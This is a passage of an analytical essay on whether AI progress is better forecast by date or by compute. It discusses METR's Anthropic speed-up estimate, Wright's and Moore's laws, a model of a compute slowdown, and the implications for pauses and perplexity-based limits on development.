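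But if the company had been unable to add compute, progress would have risen only to 1.46, and more than half of the gain would have disappeared even though Claude was just as good. Tadepalli's split is useful for predicting what a limit on research compute would do, and he uses it to argue for that kind of regulation. METR's 80% is more useful for judging whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

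The two explanations do compete if Anthropic would have added the compute anyway. Its revenue was growing extremely fast because customers found Claude useful, and more revenue pays for more chips. If Anthropic gave its researchers some of those chips simply because it could now afford to, progress would have sped up even if Claude hadn't helped them. In the table, a company in that position would reach 1.37.

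The main question is why Anthropic's research compute grew, if it did. Compute that resulted from researchers being more productive counts as part of AI's contribution, while compute that resulted from higher sales is a separate cause, at least as far as research is concerned. Both probably happened, and even Anthropic's own managers might struggle to separate them.

AI labour is also hard to separate from compute, because it runs on chips. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, and that the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth in 250 working days. An analyst who counts the chips that run these agents as research compute, and not just the chips that run experiments, will credit compute with some of the contribution that would otherwise go to AI labour.

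Research compute therefore has to be defined before anyone can collect data and chart progress against it. Individual models are also harder to place on such a chart than on one against training compute, because one experiment may improve several later models. The chart is better suited to showing how much progress a company made in a year for the compute its researchers used.

### The rest of the industry

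The best score on the industry-wide ECI rose at a steady 14 to 16 points a year up to September 2026, with no doubling in pace. If Anthropic's models were improving at 28.5 points a year, the company should have gained about 13 points relative to the industry's best score in a year, or nearly a year of the industry's progress.

Anthropic could have sped up without changing the industry's trend if it started far enough behind. Todd had already noted that its models lagged on the ECI before Mythos, and METR lists slow early progress among its reasons for caution. But catching up can explain only a temporary speed-up, because once a company has the best model, any further gains raise the record score.

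Unreleased models could explain some of the difference, because the ECI's trend includes only models that Epoch AI can score. Models 2, 3 and 4 raised METR's estimate but would not have affected the public frontier while Anthropic kept them private. If they are as good as their AECI scores suggest, the ECI should rise unusually fast after Anthropic releases them or models like them. If it doesn't, the AECI probably exaggerated the speed-up, perhaps because it favours the kinds of task at which Anthropic's models have improved most.

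Anthropic partly controls the date of that test. Tech Trenches reports that on 30 November, Amodei said the company had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. These delays would look like slower progress on a chart by date but would not appear on a chart against training compute.

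## Forecasting from dates and from compute

Forecasters can extend a trend by date or by compute. If they use compute, they first have to forecast how much of it developers will have by a future date. If they use dates, they can read the score directly off the trend line, but only by assuming that compute and everything else behind past progress will keep growing as before.

While compute grows fivefold a year, both lines forecast the same gain, 14 ECI points a year with the round numbers used earlier. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, the date line still rises 14 points a year, but a line through raw compute, at 20 points per order of magnitude, rises only 6. The equation with separate terms for compute and algorithms gives 9.3 points a year if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. After three years, the highest and lowest forecasts are 24 points apart, about the gap between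 GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Past AI scores can't show which forecast to trust, because compute has grown so steadily. Other technologies have longer records.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 with aircraft in mind, is that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips. Its general form is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, so it relates cost to the date rather than to production.

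In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these laws and several others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year and compared its forecasts with what happened in every later year, and they repeated this for every possible starting year.

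Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the gap between the two laws. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that combined time and production, but dropped it because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. They took this as a sign that the effects of time and production are hard to separate.

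The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the laws might perform alike. If cost falls at a rate m and cumulative production grows at a rate g, then:

cost ∝ e^(−mt) and production ∝ e^(gt), so cost ∝ production^(−m/g)

For example, suppose cost falls 10% a year while cumulative production grows 20% a year. Cumulative production then doubles every 3.8 years, and cost falls by a third in that time, so "a third cheaper per doubling" and "10% cheaper per year" describe the same history. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the exponents they measured closely matched Sahal's formula.

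The laws give different forecasts once production growth changes. If growth fell from 20% to 5% a year in this example, Moore's law would still predict that costs fall 10% a year, while Wright's law would predict less than 3%. But the data contain few tests of this, because annual production rarely fell much in any of the 62 technologies.

The comparison also favored Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that forecasts from Wright's law use information about future production, which a real forecaster doesn't have, while forecasts from Moore's law use only past costs. Even so, the two laws' errors were highly correlated. A forecaster who also has to guess future production could easily lose the small advantage of Wright's law. When Nagy and colleagues forecast the price of solar electricity, they used dates. They estimated a price of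 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

That range is wide, but a trend line plotted by date at least has a long record from which to estimate its errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran similar tests on 53 technologies and found that the errors followed much the same distribution after adjusting for the technology and how far ahead the forecast was. Compute-based forecasts of AI have no comparable record.

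Computer chips are the most famous case of steady progress over time, but sustaining that progress took growing effort. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Forecasting chip density by date would have worked for decades, but only because the industry kept adding researchers.

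### A model of a compute slowdown

In their 2025 paper on compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues examined how METR's time horizon would change if the inputs grew more slowly. Co-author Joel Becker says in a talk on the website AI Engineer that their starting point is that compute and the logarithm of the time horizon follow much the same line over time.

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective training compute:

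Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is research compute, and λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when there are more experiments. β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is positive and E stays constant, the percentage improvement in algorithms shrinks every year. To keep improving at a steady percentage, the developer has to keep expanding its experiments. In the long run:

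growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments both grow in line with total research and development compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms don't change. They argue that γ must be constant because both the horizon and compute have grown at steady rates.

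The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold growth. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to 2.2-fold, a horizon that used to double every 7 months would double every 14.

This is a new reason to use the steep line through raw compute, which also includes gains from better algorithms. If improvements in algorithms depend on growth in compute, a slowdown in compute also slows those improvements, and the steep slope is the right one for a long-run forecast.

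To estimate the delays, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and converted the dollars into FLOP. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
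| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings past the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one four doublings past it arrives 28 months late. The delays also grow if each increase in compute helps less than the last. In a version of the model with these diminishing returns, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive 7 years late instead of 2.

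The main assumption is that a shortage of experiments, not of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly to keep the model simple. In an appendix, they add human researchers with an exponent of 0.67, somewhat higher than the 0.55 Tadepalli used for labour at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute. In that version of the model, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, close to the 50% in the original.

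This is reassuring about human labour, but we can infer little from it about AI labour, which could grow much faster. The evidence from Llama and Qwen models doesn't test the assumption either, since it doesn't show whether algorithms would have improved more slowly with fewer experiments.

### Why straight lines keep working

Becker has since become less worried about a compute slowdown. In *Straight lines on graphs*, he argues that AI progress is remarkably regular over time and that extending the trend line has been more accurate than most people's guesses. He writes that most people who believe this were suspicious at first and changed their minds after the line predicted progress better than they did several times.

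He applies the same idea to different skills. AI systems are much better at programming than at operating a computer by sight, but their time horizons have grown at surprisingly similar rates in both. So his first guess for a skill such as writing or research judgement is that AI starts from a lower level and improves at about the usual pace.

Becker even doubts that reinforcement learning caused the apparent speed-up of 2024. The tasks METR uses may have become more like the ones developers train on, the harder tasks may happen to suit AI, or the speed-up may be due to chance, since the chart has only about 20 effective data points. He accepts that chance becomes a less plausible explanation as more data comes in.

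He thinks his own model may underestimate progress, because some algorithmic improvements don't need more compute and AI may do much more of the research. He also suspects that AI will reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown has time to matter. METR's figures give this some support. A month of work is about 167 hours, 3.8 doublings beyond the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028 at METR's long-run rate of 207 days per doubling, or in early 2027 at the 89-day rate since 2024. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would barely affect that milestone.

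But Becker says his essay illustrates the intuition more than it provides evidence for it. People whose forecasts were less accurate than a straight-line extrapolation may also write about it more than people whose forecasts were more accurate.

People discussing METR's chart on forums often make a stronger argument for dates. The same doubling time seems to hold for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came from a small industry without today's race between companies, and for later models from companies spending billions. It also seems to hold even though the big improvements had different causes, from larger training runs to reasoning. Some participants point to chips, where an informal comparison found that transistor counts tracked the date slightly better than cumulative investment and much better than yearly investment. They suspect that many feedback loops speed progress up or slow it down and roughly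 cancel out.

Defenders of date-based forecasts usually reply that a trend line plotted against date works whenever the inputs grow at a steady percentage rate, whatever their level. Spending on AI is far higher than it was in 2020, but training compute has grown about fivefold a year throughout. The early data points are also weak evidence, because GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds was almost too short to measure.

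If a massive change in investment would break the trend line, a moderate one would probably bend it, but people might not notice. If compute growth fell from fivefold to fourfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen from 207 days to 240 under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which is the upper end of the 95% range Kwa and colleagues gave for the old trend. Straight lines may seem robust partly because the data are too noisy to show moderate bends.

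### Checking date lines against results

Forecasts from dates have recently been too low on benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. If horizons doubled every 207 days, the best model of February 2026 would have reached about 5 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12. The date trend has been more accurate on the ECI. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's November data, says the company's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14.

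AI's performance on real work differs from forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam compared the two in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. His measure was the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability. Among the models METR tested, that length had doubled with every 5-point rise in ECI. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the length should double about every four months.

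The actual tasks were far shorter. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates from the ECI were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

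A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or between 15 months and almost three years of progress at METR's two rates. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers on its tasks, and an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam attributes much of the difference to benchmarks' bias toward clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade.

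His comparison is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can do unsupervised at a company. It's weaker evidence that progress is slow. OpenAI reports that agents' success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through these two figures for each month gives rough horizons:

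| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents apparently got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. By the 50% standard, OpenAI's agents improved faster than METR's long-run trend, though more slowly than its trend since 2024. By Naam's 80% standard, they hardly improved. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures are especially shaky because they lie far outside the range of tasks used to estimate them. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could have raised or lowered the figures.

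Todd's *the most important graph in ai right* describes an earlier METR result that fits the 50% figures. METR rated its tasks by how "messy" they were and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of the tasks was as messy as original research.

None of this helps much in choosing between dates and compute, because Naam's objection is to how capability is measured. A forecaster who predicted ECI scores from compute and then converted them to time horizons would have made the same mistake in the conversion as one who used dates. Testing whether dates or compute predicts progress better would require OpenAI's success rates on comparable tasks and its compute for each month, preferably through a period when compute growth changed.

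### If spending slows or AI speeds up research

The forecasts differ most when compute growth falls sharply. The table uses the round numbers from the start of this section. Its last column applies the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues to the ECI. This is reasonable because the index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon.

| Growth in compute | ECI points a year by date | If algorithms keep their pace | If algorithms depend on compute |
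|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year, as now | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2× a year | 14 | 9.3 | 6 |
| None | 14 | 5.7 | 0 eventually |

If spending slows around 2030, the first two or three years after that should show which column is closest. The pattern in the last column would take some time to appear, because algorithms would at first keep benefiting from earlier experiments. Someone who extends a straight-line trend over time can still expect it to bend after a large enough change, but can't calculate from the trend how large the bend will be. A compute forecast makes that calculation possible, but any errors in the spending forecast carry over into it.

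Neither dates nor compute give good forecasts if AI itself speeds up research. A trend line through past models by date gives no reason to expect faster progress, so it would not have predicted the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues would not have predicted it either, because its equation doesn't include labour. In that model, progress fades to nothing if compute stays constant, however good the AI researchers become.

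If the model includes labour, AI could in principle make up for the missing compute, but it would have to be extremely productive. The model's exponents imply that if training and experimental compute both stopped growing, effective research labour would have to grow more than 40-fold a year to keep the horizon lengthening at its old rate.

AI might supply some of that growth by improving itself. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, then with these exponents the doubled research labour eventually makes algorithms only about 1.55 times more efficient. That raises labour 1.55-fold, which makes algorithms another 1.32 times more efficient, and the gains keep shrinking. For progress to speed up at constant compute, each doubling in efficiency would have to roughly triple the useful research AI can do. This is possible if the AI systems doing the research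 become more capable as well as more numerous, but nobody has measured this effect.

OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the question, because its compute hasn't been constant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, as coding agents and compute became more available. OpenAI expects compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks disappear. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). For Anthropic, METR gave more weight to automation than to investment in research and compute.

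### Pauses and limits on AI

The choice of axis also affects estimates of how much a pause would achieve. It is natural to assume that a one-year pause delays everything by a year when forecasting from dates, but when forecasting from compute, the delay depends on what the pause stops.

Suppose developers agree not to train new frontier models for a year. If they keep buying chips and running experiments, their first models after the pause will have the compute and algorithms they would have had anyway, and scores will jump back to the old trend line. If they stop experiments but keep buying chips, those models will score 5.7 points below the line, about five months behind. They lose the whole year only if they also stop buying chips.

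*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out what this could mean for an agreement between two rival countries. In its model, the speed of AI progress depends on how capable current AI systems are and on the square root of research compute. Compute doubles every six months, so a country's capacity for research doubles every year, even if it is obeying a pause and leaving that capacity unused.

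One country starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly breaks the pause agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If it cheats after obeying for a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The gap between the countries' models stays the same during the pause, but the later the follower cheats, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

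A shorter response time calls for more monitoring. Gan assumes that each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In his main example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while chips that double every three months shorten it to 10.9 months. By the same logic, a treaty that also limited new chips could last longer.

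Gan chose the countries' values and costs for illustration, so the months aren't forecasts. The response time shrinks because he assumes that progress depends on compute. If progress followed the calendar, a follower that cheated in the second year would need as long to catch up as one that cheated on the first day. A government that judges progress by date could therefore accept inspections that become too slow as the pause goes on.

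Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are being used for, because Gan's pause allows safety research, which uses the same hardware. That could be hard to find out. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an*, reports that Anthropic didn't let METR assess how it divided its research compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

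Under a fixed cap on training compute, developers could still gain 5.7 ECI points a year if algorithms improve threefold a year. To hold capability constant at that rate of improvement, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year, but nobody knows the rate precisely. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, limiting experiments as well would gradually slow these gains.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on thresholds they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of the model itself and another way to express its loss in predicting text. Pachocki didn't say what the first threshold should be.

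A limit on perplexity would cover improvements in pre-training from better algorithms as well as from more compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers such a limit much better than one on compute alone. But companies measure perplexity on different text and divide it into tokens differently, so they would first have to agree on a common test.

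Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from post-training. In OpenAI's own data, it differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.
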